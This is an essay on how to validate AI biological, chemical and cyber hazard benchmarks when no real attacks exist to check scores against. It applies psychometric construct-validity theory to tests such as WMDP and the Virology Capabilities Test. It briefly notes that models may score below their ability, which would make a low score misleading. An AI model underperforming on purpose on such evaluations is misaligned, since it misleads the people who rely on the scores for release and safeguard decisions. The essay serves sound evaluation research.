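# Validating AI Hazard Benchmarks When the Harm Cannot Be Observed

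## What hazard benchmarks test, and why their scores cannot be checked against attacks

A hazard benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks meant to show whether an AI model could help someone cause serious biological, chemical or cyber harm. Most of the models tested are large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and can answer questions, write code and, when developers connect them to other software, work through long tasks on their own. AI companies run these benchmarks before releasing a new model and use the scores to help decide which safeguards it needs.

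Researchers usually check a test by comparing its scores with the outcome it is supposed to predict. For hazard benchmarks that outcome would be an attack, and there is no public record of anyone carrying out a biological or chemical attack with an AI model's help. Cyber security is a partial exception because AI agents have broken into real computer systems, which gives researchers a few outcomes to compare with the scores. Elsewhere, evaluators have to rely on indirect checks. Psychologists developed most of these for traits such as anxiety, which nobody can observe directly. They call the thing a test is meant to measure its construct. Construct validation means testing whether scores behave as a theory of the construct predicts.

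### The main types of test

The multiple-choice exam is the cheapest type to run. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of several thousand four-option questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cyber security. The questions cost more than $200,000 to develop. They cover knowledge close to the dangerous facts, because a public list of those facts would help attackers. A program marks the answers, so anyone can repeat the exam on a new model. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) count 1,273 questions on biology and 408 on chemistry, and think many of them resemble a science quiz more than a real task.

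SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, built a harder test, the Virology Capabilities Test. Each question describes a problem in a virology experiment, often with an image, and the model has to work out what went wrong. The questions require tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists normally pick up at the bench, and the writers aimed for problems whose answers are not on the internet. Ho and Berg cite an average score of 22.1% for virologists who had internet access and answered only questions in their own sub-fields. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21.1% for experts on the part of the test without images. Models do better, and the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology protocols.

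Agentic benchmarks come closer to testing laboratory work than question-and-answer benchmarks do, because they give an AI agent, a model that can run programs and search the web, a job to finish. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) sets three such jobs: designing pieces of DNA that join up correctly, getting a design past the screening that DNA suppliers apply to orders, and writing the code for a laboratory robot. A program checks the finished work against fixed criteria and gives partial credit. Biologists with a PhD or equivalent experience, and at least two years of programming, attempted the same jobs with up to five hours for each. Their mean scores on the three jobs were 0.33, 0.22 and 0.20 out of 1, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.94, 0.78 and 1.00.

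That gap probably makes the models look better than they are. Liu and colleagues note that some biologists lost points to coding errors, and that an expert would more naturally design DNA in a dedicated program than write a script. Three of the eight models also have no score on the screening task because they refused every attempt.

Cyber tests come in two main forms. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the organisers hide a short string of text, the flag, inside a program or server with a deliberate weakness, and the agent proves that it found and used the weakness by returning the flag. Cybench, a public benchmark, consists of such exercises from competitions for human security teams. A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which an agent attempts a multi-step attack. For example, the agent might start with very little access to a company's office network and have to move from machine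 to machine to reach protected data. A range also tests whether the agent can complete many steps in sequence and keep track of them, whereas a capture-the-flag exercise can end once the agent finds a single weakness.

Developers use the scores in their written safety policies. A policy names a capability threshold, such as the ability to give meaningful help to a novice who wants to make a biological weapon. When testing cannot rule out that a model has reached the threshold, the company adds safeguards such as filters on the model's inputs and outputs, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Policies do not always specify how a score leads to a decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy that lists WMDP and Cybench among its preliminary tests, and marks it down for not giving a score at which safeguards would begin.

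### The missing criterion

Suppose a university gives its applicants an entrance test, admits some of them, and a year later compares their test scores with their grades. The grades are the criterion outcome, the real-world result that the score is supposed to predict, and the comparison is criterion validation. Its usual summary is the correlation coefficient:

r = cov(x, y) / (s_x × s_y)

Here x is the test score and y is the grade. The covariance, cov(x, y), measures how much they rise and fall together, and the standard deviations, s_x and s_y, measure how widely each is spread. The correlation runs from −1 to 1. *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement* reports that in 1951 Cureton defined validity as the correlation between test scores and "true" criterion scores.

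The formula gives no correlation for a biological hazard benchmark. If x is each of twenty models' scores and y is the number of biological attacks in which each model helped, every y is zero. That makes s_y zero too, so the formula divides by zero and the correlation is undefined. A single attack would hardly help, because whether the benchmark looked valid would then depend on which model the attacker happened to choose. With one y equal to 1 and nineteen equal to 0, the formula reduces to r = z/√19, where z is the number of standard deviations by which the attacker's model scored above the average. If that model scored 1.5 standard deviations above the average, r would be about 0.34. If it scored 1.5 below, r would be about −0.34.

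Attacks of this kind are rare. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) mentions the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and the American anthrax letters of 2001, both from long before language models, and cites estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the skills and materials needed for such an attack.

Successful prevention would also distort the record, even if attempted attacks became common. A model that scores high gets stronger safeguards. If nobody then manages to misuse it, the data will pair a high score with no harm, and a good benchmark will look worthless. Universities face a mild version of this problem when they check admissions tests against grades, because the applicants they reject never get any.

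When an attack does happen, investigators still have to work out whether AI made a difference. This is hard even in cyber security, where incidents are common. Bengio and colleagues cite an 87% rise in one year in ransomware attacks (which lock a victim's files until the victim pays) on industrial organisations, but they judge AI's contribution to be limited and warn that attack counts can also rise because detection improves. After a biological attack, investigators would need the attacker's conversations with the model and some estimate of how far the same person would have got with only a search engine.

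Nobody can responsibly wait for the data either. A university that admits the wrong students can change its test the next year, but validating a hazard benchmark against real attacks would mean waiting until people had died. Researchers also cannot stage the outcome. Bengio and colleagues point out that realistic studies of weapons development could break national security law or the conventions on biological and chemical weapons, so researchers use harmless stand-ins such as culturing low-risk bacteria.

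### Evidence that does not need an attack

Many psychological traits also lack a satisfactory criterion. In 1955 the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced the word "construct" for an attribute that a tester postulates and infers from performance, and proposed checking it through a network of expected relations with other things. The profession's rulebook is now *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education. It defines validity as how well evidence and theory support a particular reading of the scores for a particular use, so no test is valid in general. WMDP might be a sound way to find out whether an attempt to remove hazardous knowledge from a model has worked, but a poor way to decide whether to release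 the model.

The *Standards* name five sources of evidence. The first is test content, meaning how well the questions represent the construct. *Evidence for Test Validation* (Sireci and Benítez, 2023) describes a study in which reading teachers rated how well each question in an adult reading test measured its objective. By their ratings, 73% of the questions were adequate, and the rest needed revision or removal. Biosecurity experts could rate the questions in a hazard benchmark in the same way.

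Evidence from response processes concerns how test-takers arrive at their answers. In a quality-of-life survey that Sireci and Benítez report, Spanish respondents counted their wider relatives as "family" while Dutch respondents mostly thought of their household, so the same answer meant different things in the two countries. Similarly, a model's correct answer to a virology question means something different if the model picked the option from its wording without knowing any virology.

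Internal structure is the pattern of relations among the questions. If a benchmark is meant to measure one skill, models that do well on half of the questions should do well on the other half. Internal structure includes reliability, which a California State Personnel Board manual on selection for public jobs describes as the consistency of measurements when the testing procedure is repeated. More exactly, reliability is the share of the variation in scores that would recur with equivalent questions or fresh runs. If the scores of a group of models have a variance of 100 and chance accounts for 20 of that, the reliability is 0.8. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that high reliability does not establish validity, because a benchmark can give the same score every time and still leave out much of the construct.

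The fourth source, relations to other variables, includes comparisons between tests as well as the criterion comparison that hazard benchmarks lack. Convergent evidence is agreement between different tests of the same construct. Discriminant evidence is a weaker relation between tests of different constructs than between tests of the same one. In an example from Sireci and Benítez, 178 students took two separate sets of reading and mathematics tests. The two reading tests correlated at 0.73 and the two mathematics tests at 0.67, while the correlations between reading and mathematics ranged from 0.45 to 0.50. Two virology benchmarks should similarly agree with each other more closely than either agrees with a test of hacking. Researchers can check this without anyone being harmed, but *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes AI evaluation's attention to construct validity as limited.

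The last of the five is consequences, meaning what happens when people act on the scores. Developers may withhold a useful tool from vaccine researchers if a benchmark overstates the danger, or release a dangerous model if it understates the danger. Sireci and Benítez give consequences particular weight because these actions are what affect people.

### Whether the tests deserve their influence

Peppin and colleagues think that policymakers have relied too heavily on weak studies. They argue that showing AI increases biological risk requires a sound threat model (an account of how a model's help would lead to harm) and a robust way to test it. They found the research speculative or methodologically immature on both counts. Much of their evidence comes from uplift studies, experiments that compare how well people do a task with and without an AI model. An early one involved at most about a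 dozen students and had no comparison group with internet access alone. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, tested 45 participants and OpenAI tested 100, and neither found a statistically significant gain. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but gave too few details for outsiders to judge it.

Peppin and colleagues also objected that these studies concern information and planning, an early stage in a chain that ends with someone making and releasing a biological agent. They knew of no study that connected the early stage to the later ones, so they advised against relying on assessments that "lack theoretical validity or methodological rigor".

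Their further conclusion, that the models of the day posed no immediate risk, now has less support than their complaint about method. It was based on models of the GPT-4 generation, and Bengio and colleagues report a later uplift study in which models without safeguards gave substantial help on stand-in tasks for acquiring a biological weapon. On method, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) still describes construct validity as often unestablished, because accuracy on written or simulated tasks may not predict performance in a laboratory. Developers sometimes acknowledge the limits of their own tests. For example, the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) states that its biological and chemical tests do not cover every capability that could matter in real use.

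People who build and study the benchmarks mostly accept these limits, and defend the tests by comparing them with the alternatives. Ho and Berg argue that benchmarks are the only type of evaluation whose results anyone can easily compare over time and between companies, and that readers can at least inspect sample questions. By their count, benchmarks made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Companies' private tests are often opaque. In one trial of Claude Opus 4, people with only internet access scored 25%, and Anthropic set a danger threshold at five times that score. Nobody could reach that threshold if the scale stops at 100%, and Anthropic published neither the scale's range nor the marking scheme. Laboratory trials with human participants would provide more evidence, but they may cost too much to repeat for every release.

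Much of the disagreement is about the burden of proof. Peppin and colleagues want evidence that AI has raised the risk, which benchmarks do not supply. Anthropic instead used the scores to judge whether it could rule the risk out. Li and colleagues and Ho and Berg agree that low scores are reassuring but high scores are ambiguous, because a model may know the facts and still be unable to guide anyone through the work. Ho and Berg therefore found no strong evidence that models enable amateurs to build biological weapons, but they still thought Anthropic was largely right to add safeguards.

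This position seems reasonable, but even the claim that a low score is reassuring needs validation, because a low score means little if the questions miss what an attacker would need or if the model performed below its ability. That claim also applies to fewer and fewer cases. Ho and Berg found in June 2025 that models already scored near the top of most public biology benchmarks, with the Virology Capabilities Test as the main exception. Once every new model scores high, a benchmark can no longer help rule out dangerous capabilities, and the release decision depends on what a high score means.

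## Stating what a score is supposed to mean

Suppose a model correctly answers 60% of the questions on a virology troubleshooting test. Its developer might conclude that the model knows a lot of virology, that it can diagnose failed experiments, that it can help a beginner rescue one, or that it needs stronger safeguards before release. Each conclusion needs different evidence. An evaluator who has not chosen one in advance can settle on whichever the data support, so the first task in validating a benchmark is to write down which conclusion its scores are meant to support.

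Writing down what a score is supposed to mean also shows whether people interpret it the same way. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, imagine one psychologist who uses "aggressiveness" only for open assault on others and a colleague who also counts repressed hostility. Evidence that persuades the colleague that a test measures aggressiveness may persuade the psychologist that it does not. Evaluators may likewise disagree about "troubleshooting virology work", with one taking it to mean naming the fault in a written description and another taking it to mean getting a beginner's experiment to work.

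### Three accounts of validity

Cronbach and Meehl argued that a construct gets its meaning from its place in a nomological network, a written set of expected relations between the construct, other constructs and observable scores. The relations can be statistical tendencies. At least some of them must involve something observable, or nobody could test the network.

Their example is a test that correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough for anyone who only wants to predict sweating. A psychologist who claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety also has to look for the other relations that a theory of anxiety predicts. In the example, the test correlates at 0.45 with ratings of tenseness by people who know the students and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and patients with a diagnosed anxiety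 state have higher average scores. The lack of a correlation can also help rule out other explanations. If the test measured academic ambition instead, it should have correlated with social class and career aims, but it hardly did.

A network can start from a poor criterion. In Cronbach and Meehl's account, people first judged temperature by touch, and they placed some trust in the mercury thermometer because its readings roughly matched their judgments. The thermometer then proved more regular than touch, for example in showing almost the same reading whenever samples of the same material melted. Physicists eventually explained why mercury expands, and nobody now checks a thermometer by touch. Expert opinion about which models seem dangerous might serve as a similar starting criterion for hazard benchmarks.

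Samuel Messick shifted attention from the construct to how people use scores. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, he rejected the division of validity into separate content, criterion and construct types, partly because it ignored the social consequences of using a test. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, Kane (2013) developed an argument-based approach. The evaluator sets out every inference and assumption that leads from the test-taker's responses to the conclusion, then judges whether the argument is complete and each part is plausible. Kane adds that validating an interpretation does not validate a use that rests on it. For example, good evidence that a model can diagnose failed experiments would not settle whether to withhold the model from vaccine researchers. The definition of validity in the *Standards* also focuses on use.

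Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, proposed a simpler account, in which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. They therefore want researchers to study how the attribute affects the scores rather than how it relates to other attributes. Their account assumes more than the others do. Hood (2009), in *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism*, argues that a test can be valid in this sense only if some form of scientific realism is true, which is roughly the view that the unobservable things in a successful theory exist.

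The accounts can lead to different verdicts on the same benchmark. Suppose models get virology questions right by spotting the most carefully worded option, and stronger models are better at this. Their scores will rise with general ability and correlate with scores on any other protocol test that has the same flaw. By Borsboom and colleagues' definition, the benchmark is invalid because knowledge of virology did not produce the differences in score. An evaluator who follows Cronbach and Meehl will notice the flaw only if the network includes a prediction that the flawed test fails, and one who follows Kane will notice it only after writing down the assumption that models answer from knowledge.

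An evaluator can easily check one such prediction by showing the model the answer options without the question. A model that relies on knowledge of virology should then score close to chance, while one that relies on the wording of the options will keep much of its score.

### One claim, link by link

Evaluators who use Kane's approach usually divide a claim into four inferences, called scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision. The claim here is "this score shows that the model can help a novice troubleshoot virology work".

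Scoring turns the model's answers into a number. It assumes that the answer key is right and that the marking rules make sense. The rule for refusals, for example, can change the score substantially. If a model refuses 30 questions out of 100 and gets 42 of the other 70 right, it scores 42% if refusals count as errors and 60% if they are left out. Experts can check the key, and anyone with the transcripts can mark them again.

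Generalisation extends the score from this set of questions to all questions of the same kind. It assumes that the questions are a fair sample and that another run would give a similar result. Evaluators can test both assumptions by writing more questions and running the model again.

Extrapolation leads from the test to the laboratory, and this is the link that lacks data. A test question comes from an expert, who has already noticed the problem and selected the relevant details. A novice has to notice that something is wrong, tell the model the right things, understand the reply and carry it out by hand. Suppose that novices report the right details half the time, that the model then finds the fault 60% of the time, and that novices manage the remedy half the time. The chance of rescuing the experiment is

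0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15

If novices reported the details and managed the remedy 90% of the time each, the chance of rescuing an experiment would be 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9, or about 0.49. The benchmark supplies only the 0.6, so the same score could mean very different amounts of help. The claim also depends on how well novices do without the model. If they rescue 10% of their experiments with a search engine and 15% with the model, the model has added five percentage points. Researchers have to watch novices work to get the other numbers, and they have run few such laboratory trials.

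This inference is much safer for human test-takers. A virologist who can explain in writing why an experiment failed has usually spent years at the bench and taught students there, and so can usually help others too. But a language model may have learned the answers from text alone.

The decision step goes from the capability to an action, such as adding safeguards. It depends on how much harm the help could lead to, how well the safeguards work and how much they hinder legitimate users. Some of this is a judgement about values, which more data cannot settle. A complete argument would still give the score at which the developer acts and explain why the developer chose it.

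### Ruling a capability out and ruling it in

The claim about novices is a rule-in claim, meaning a claim that a high score is a sign of the capability. The corresponding rule-out claim is that a model with a low score cannot give this help. Ho and Berg, like Li and colleagues, trust the rule-out claim more, and a small calculation shows when they would be right.

Suppose that 100 of 200 models can help a novice, and that 95 of those capable models score above some line. 60 of the 100 incapable models also score above it, because they answer factual questions correctly but give advice that a novice cannot use. Of the 45 models below the line, 5 are capable, so a low score reduces the chance that a model is capable from 50% to 11%. Of the 155 models above the line, 95 are capable, so a high score raises that chance only to 61%.

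The rule-out claim therefore needs capable models to score high almost always. If only 70 of the 100 capable models scored above the line, the low scorers would include 30 capable models and 40 incapable ones. A low-scoring model would then have a 43% chance of being capable, which is too high for a low score to be reassuring. The rule-in claim instead needs incapable models to score high only rarely. Harder questions may help with that, but they weaken the rule-out claim if they cause some capable models to fail.

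In practice, evaluators know neither rate. To estimate them, they would need a set of models whose effect on novices they had already measured, and these measurements are the same data that the extrapolation lacks.

Someone who cites a score as evidence that AI has made biological attacks easier needs the rule-in claim, but a developer can add safeguards without it, as Anthropic did because it could not rule a capability out.

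### The case for networks in testing language models

Freiesleben (2026) argues in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that researchers who test language models should start from Cronbach and Meehl's account. His main example is reasoning, and he objects that researchers borrow such words from psychology without the standards psychologists use to justify them. Readers who learn that a model "reasons" will assume that it has the related abilities of a person who reasons well.

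Freiesleben thinks Borsboom and colleagues' causal account asks for too much, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute, beyond behaving in ways that resemble human reasoning. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study what the internal parts of a model do, might one day find such an attribute. So far, he says, they have mostly found mechanisms for narrow things such as addition or the Golden Gate Bridge. A defender of the causal account could reply that nobody should then attribute capabilities to models, but Freiesleben considers this too restrictive because capability terms help people describe and predict what models do.

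He objects that Messick and Kane's account gives little help in working out what the construct is. It concentrates on inferences from the score, and it includes so many ethical and practical questions under validity that validity itself becomes hard to identify. He also points out that Kane himself accepted that inferences about theoretical constructs usually need a network to support them.

Borsboom's objection to networks is that few psychological terms, if any, can be defined by their relations to other terms. Freiesleben replies that psychologists' networks may simply have been too small, since it is difficult to give the same people a large number of tests. A language model can take as many tests as the researcher likes, but the number of test-takers matters too. There are few frontier models, and those from the same developer share data and methods, so they are not independent subjects.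 Schimmack writes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers in psychology have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify validity with networks, and that the construct validity of many popular measures remains unknown.

Borsboom also holds that correlations, however large, cannot establish validity. Freiesleben partly concedes this. If a real capability causes the scores, it should produce systematic correlations, so a network that fits the data is necessary for validity but does not prove it. If no such cause exists, the fit still gives some justification for using the psychological term.

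His case also applies to hazard benchmarks, but with a different emphasis. "Helping a novice troubleshoot" is less abstract than "reasoning", and researchers can watch it happen with harmless organisms, so there is less reason to worry about whether the construct exists. He also recommends putting meaning first only until attention turns to the legal and ethical implications of the scores, after which he says researchers should draw on Kane's tradition. Hazard scores already affect releases, so it makes sense to use Kane's chain to state the whole claim and a network to gather evidence for the extrapolation link.

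### Building a small network

The first of Freiesleben's four steps is to define the network before designing any test. The researcher specifies the target capability as a weighted combination of tasks and states how it relates to other capabilities. For troubleshooting, the tasks might include diagnosing a fault from a description, interpreting an image of a result, choosing what to check next and explaining the remedy to a beginner.

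The weights need a reason, because they can change which model looks more dangerous. Suppose model A scores 0.80 on diagnosis and 0.40 on explanation, while model B scores 0.60 and 0.70. If diagnosis has a weight of 0.75 and explanation 0.25, A scores higher overall, with 0.70 to B's 0.63 or so. With equal weights, B scores higher, with 0.65 to A's 0.60.

For human reasoning, the researcher can take the structure from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which Freiesleben says is widely regarded as the best-supported framework for measuring mental abilities. It puts narrow tasks, such as continuing a number sequence, at the bottom, broad capabilities, such as reasoning, in the middle, and a general factor, g, at the top. The general factor explains why people who do well in one capability tend to do well in others. The theory describes people, and models' abilities may be organised differently.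 Freiesleben would still start from it, because it keeps a word like "reasoning" close to its ordinary meaning, and revise it where models diverge.

Hazardous capability has no established theory of this kind. The nearest substitute is a threat model. Its steps can supply a list of tasks and grounds for weighting them, since help with the step that stops most people should count for more. But unlike the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which predicts how human abilities relate to one another, a threat model does not usually predict whether an AI model that is good at one step will be good at another. The general capability factor, the single dimension that accounts for most differences between models across many benchmarks, could take the place of g. The middle level, where "virology troubleshooting" would be grouped with related abilities, is mostly empty.

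Cronbach and Meehl thought a researcher could start without a mature theory. They expected a new construct to have few known relations and a rather vague meaning, and they accepted this as long as the reasoning was public and some of it led to observations. The table below is a preliminary sketch of such relations. Its sizes are illustrative judgements and do not come from a study. They are correlations across models, except in the last row, which concerns people.

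| Compared with the virology troubleshooting score | Expected relation | Reason | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other tests of laboratory protocols | Positive, about 0.8 | Both need practical knowledge of how experiments fail | A correlation no higher than the one with competition mathematics |
| Chemistry knowledge | Positive, about 0.65 | Models that learned more science know more of both subjects, but chemistry facts rarely explain a failed virology experiment | A correlation as high as the one with other protocol tests |
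| General capability factor | Positive, about 0.7 | Diagnosis needs reading, reasoning and broad knowledge | A correlation near 0, or one so close to 1 that nothing specific to virology is left |
| Competition mathematics | Positive, about 0.55, but near 0 among models of equal general capability | The two tests share no subject matter | A clear relation among models of equal general capability |
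| Laboratory results of novices who use the model | Positive, about 0.4 | Good advice helps, but results also depend on manual skill, equipment and time | Novices with high-scoring models do no better than novices with low-scoring ones |
| Professional background of human test-takers | Virologists score well above other biologists | People learn this kind of troubleshooting at the bench | Other biologists do equally well |

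If virology troubleshooting correlates with general capability at 0.7, competition mathematics correlates with it at 0.8, and nothing else connects the two tests, their expected correlation is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. If two protocol tests each correlate with general capability at 0.7, the same calculation gives 0.49. An observed correlation of 0.8 between them would need an explanation beyond general capability, such as shared laboratory knowledge.

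Freiesleben's second step is to design a benchmark for each task. The questions have to represent the task, and the models must not have seen them in training. Two benchmarks built independently for the same task should agree closely. When a score stands in for a real-world ability, Freiesleben also asks for criterion validity. For example, someone who picks a model to fill in tax forms because of its reasoning score should check that the score predicts success with tax forms. A hazard benchmark cannot meet this condition for attacks, which makes the novices' results in the table especially important.

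In the third step, the researcher combines the task scores for each available model and compares the resulting correlations with the expected ones. These estimates are imprecise when there are few models. With twenty independent models, an observed correlation of 0.55 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.14 to 0.80, so on its own it could hardly distinguish the table's prediction for mathematics from its prediction for other protocol tests. The variety of the predictions also matters, not only their number. Cronbach and Meehl give more weight to successful predictions about very different kinds of observation, so agreement with five written protocol tests would count for less than agreement with one written test and a laboratory result.

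They also show how correlations can put rough limits on how much of a score reflects the construct. Their example is a test of creativity, which the theory defines as independent of knowledge. If the test correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, at least 0.40², or 16%, of its reliable variance is irrelevant to creativity. If it also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires creativity, tentatively at least 36% is relevant. The relevant share would then lie between 36% and 84%.

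Applying the same method mechanically to the virology test would be a mistake. Its correlation of 0.55 with competition mathematics means the two share about 30% of their variance, but that 30% is irrelevant only if the construct excludes general reasoning. Diagnosing a fault takes reasoning, and reasoning well may make a model more dangerous. Whoever writes the claim has to decide whether it covers everything that lets a model help a novice or only what is specific to virology. A release decision probably needs the broader version.

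### When a prediction fails

Freiesleben's fourth and hardest step is to resolve conflicts between the network and the data. A prediction always depends on several assumptions, so its failure does not show which one is false. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem. In test validation, Cronbach and Meehl distinguish three possible reasons for a failed prediction: the test does not measure the construct, the theory is wrong, or the study did not test the prediction properly.

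Suppose a model does very well on the virology test, but novices who use it do no better in the laboratory than novices with a search engine. The test may be flawed, perhaps because the model recognised problems from its training data. The theory may be wrong if good advice cannot make up for novices' poor manual skill. Or the trial may have been too small to detect a benefit. If the model raised novices' success rate from 20% to 40%, a trial with 20 people in each group would reach the usual level of statistical significance less than a third of the time.

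Further evidence can help separate these explanations. If the model only recognised familiar problems, its score should fall on newly written ones. If manual skill was the obstacle, experts who read the conversations should find that the advice was mostly correct and that the novices understood it. A larger trial would show whether the null result was due to chance. None of these checks is conclusive, because each relies on its own assumptions.

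Cronbach and Meehl would base the choice on how well earlier evidence supports the test and the theory. If a child scores 135 on an established intelligence test and three teachers complain that he is stupid, a psychologist will trust the test and ask what else affected his schoolwork or the teachers' opinion. When neither the test nor the theory has much support, they say, a failed prediction shows only that the connection between them is undependable. Freiesleben thinks that with language models, researchers should often suspect the benchmark first, because machine learning researchers are only beginning to validate their tests carefully. His advice is sensible for reasoning, where the theory is strong, but it gives less guidance for hazardous capability, where the theory is weak too.

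Whoever interprets the failure may have an interest in the answer. A developer that wants to release a model can blame a worrying score on a bad test, and a critic can dismiss a reassuring trial just as easily. Evaluators can partly guard against this by filling in the last column of the table before they see any results. Cronbach and Meehl add a stricter rule that a theory revised afterwards needs new data, because the researcher may have shaped the revision to fit the old data.

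They also would not let anyone base a final decision on a test until evidence supports it, and would treat its results at most as suggestions to confirm by other means. A clinic can often follow this rule by not using a new test yet. An AI developer has to decide about a release whether or not its tests are ready, so the rule works better there as a warning against relying on one benchmark than as a ban on using it.

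### How often benchmark designers define and justify what they measure

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed language model benchmarks published at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search and screening by a language model narrowed 46,114 articles to 522, from which 29 expert reviewers selected 445. The reviewers then answered 21 questions about each benchmark, including how the article defined the phenomenon the benchmark was meant to measure and what evidence it gave for its claims.

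Of the articles, 78.2% defined the phenomenon, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, meaning that the phenomenon had many possible definitions or no clear one. So only about 41% of the benchmarks had a definition that was both stated and widely agreed. Evidence for construct validity was given in 53.4% of the articles, but the standard was not very demanding, since an argument that the tasks resembled real ones could count. Only 35.2% compared the benchmark with others for similar phenomena, which tests the most basic prediction in a network, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

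These percentages are somewhat uncertain. When two reviewers independently coded the same 46 articles, their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The general pattern would probably hold despite a fair amount of disagreement over individual cases.

Bean and colleagues also use GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, to show how to state a claim well. They consider it a generally valid measure of performance on school mathematics, although some models had probably seen the questions in training. Its creators also presented it as a way to probe "informal reasoning", and Bean and colleagues wanted a clearer account of how school problems relate to logical reasoning in general. People could make a similar leap with a virology test, by assuming that a model that answers written questions correctly could also help with an attack.

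Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks intended to help prevent or reduce harm from AI. They coded which risks each benchmark covered, how it quantified them and how it related its measurements to the world. Only 79 of the benchmarks (38%) explicitly grounded their definitions or stand-in measures in an established framework, external regulations or social standards. This criterion is stricter than offering any definition, which is what Bean and colleagues' 78.2% measures, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

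Yu and colleagues found that 81% of the safety benchmarks covered only known risks with predefined triggers, and 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels. The reviewers describe the usual result as a stand-in for a stand-in, because designers turn an abstract idea of safety into a set of prompts and then reduce the model's responses to a score. For example, halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm to users.

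One of their remedies is to connect the score to how often people make a request:

estimated exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries of that type

In their example, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hateful content. In a collection of real chatbot conversations, these topics made up 0.05% and 0.14% of queries. The formula gives about 11 harmful exposures per million queries for self-harm and 69 for hateful content, a sixfold difference despite similar refusal rates. But the calculation depends on records of ordinary use, which would contain little information about the rare person determined to build a weapon. In such a case, the severity of one success would matter far more than the frequency of requests.

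Neither review gives separate figures for hazard benchmarks. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may miss tests that companies publish without peer review, including some that developers rely on before releasing a model. Many of the benchmarks that Yu and colleagues studied measure whether a model produces harmful or biased output, so a refusal counts as a good result. On a test of hazardous capability, a refusal can hide what the evaluator wants to measure.

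## Checking what the questions cover and what they leave out

A benchmark can include only a sample of the questions a novice might ask a model. Content evidence, the first of the five sources of evidence in the *Standards*, concerns how well that sample represents the capability being tested. If a test leaves out important parts of the capability, the problem is called construct underrepresentation. Evaluators can check for it before they run any model, because they need only the questions, a threat model and some experts.

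### Building a coverage table

The evaluator starts by listing the steps in the threat model and the skill each step requires. A list based on the questions instead would show no gaps, because it would omit any step that has no questions. Two people then separately assign each question to a step, or to none, and discuss any disagreements. The evaluator counts the questions for each step, then asks experts who did not write the questions to rate each question's relevance.

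The experts need a fairly specific threat model to check what the questions cover. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting biological and chemical evaluations, gives sample wording that describes a small group of users with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, many of whom find specialised laboratory technique a major barrier. With that description, a reviewer can see why a troubleshooting question matters. The sample also discloses that the test does not specifically include pathogens that people have used as weapons.

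The table below describes an invented test of 100 questions. A question counts as relevant if at least three of four reviewers say it is.

| Step | Skill | Questions | Relevant questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Knowing the background science | 46 | 20 |
| Obtaining materials | Dealing with suppliers | 4 | 3 |
| Laboratory work | Carrying out a procedure by hand | 0 | 0 |
| Finding faults | Working out why an experiment failed | 22 | 19 |
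| Checking the product | Interpreting measurements | 10 | 8 |
| None | General science | 18 | 0 |

Only half of the questions are relevant, and none concerns laboratory work. The uneven coverage also distorts the total score. Suppose model A correctly answers all the planning and general science questions, and model B correctly answers all the others. A scores 64% and B scores 36%, although B's correct answers cover three of the steps and A's cover only one. Giving the four tested steps equal weight changes the scores to 25% for A and 75% for B, but it can't make up for the lack of questions about laboratory work.

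Some designers already check coverage in roughly this way. Fifteen experts with PhDs wrote the 542 prompts in *BioTIER* (2026), which tests whether models refuse dangerous biology requests and still answer legitimate ones. Each prompt went through three rounds of review and needed consensus approval. The designers then analysed coverage by theme, type of agent and kind of prompt, and wrote more prompts to fill the gaps.

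### Why WMDP tests around the hazardous knowledge

WMDP has 1,273 questions on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cyber security. Li and colleagues wanted to keep dangerous facts out of a public test, so they asked about precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge. A precursor is something that more dangerous work builds on, such as an established line of research. A neighbour is less sensitive knowledge from the same topic, as in much of the chemistry set. A component is one of several parts that an attacker would have to combine, as in many of the cyber questions.

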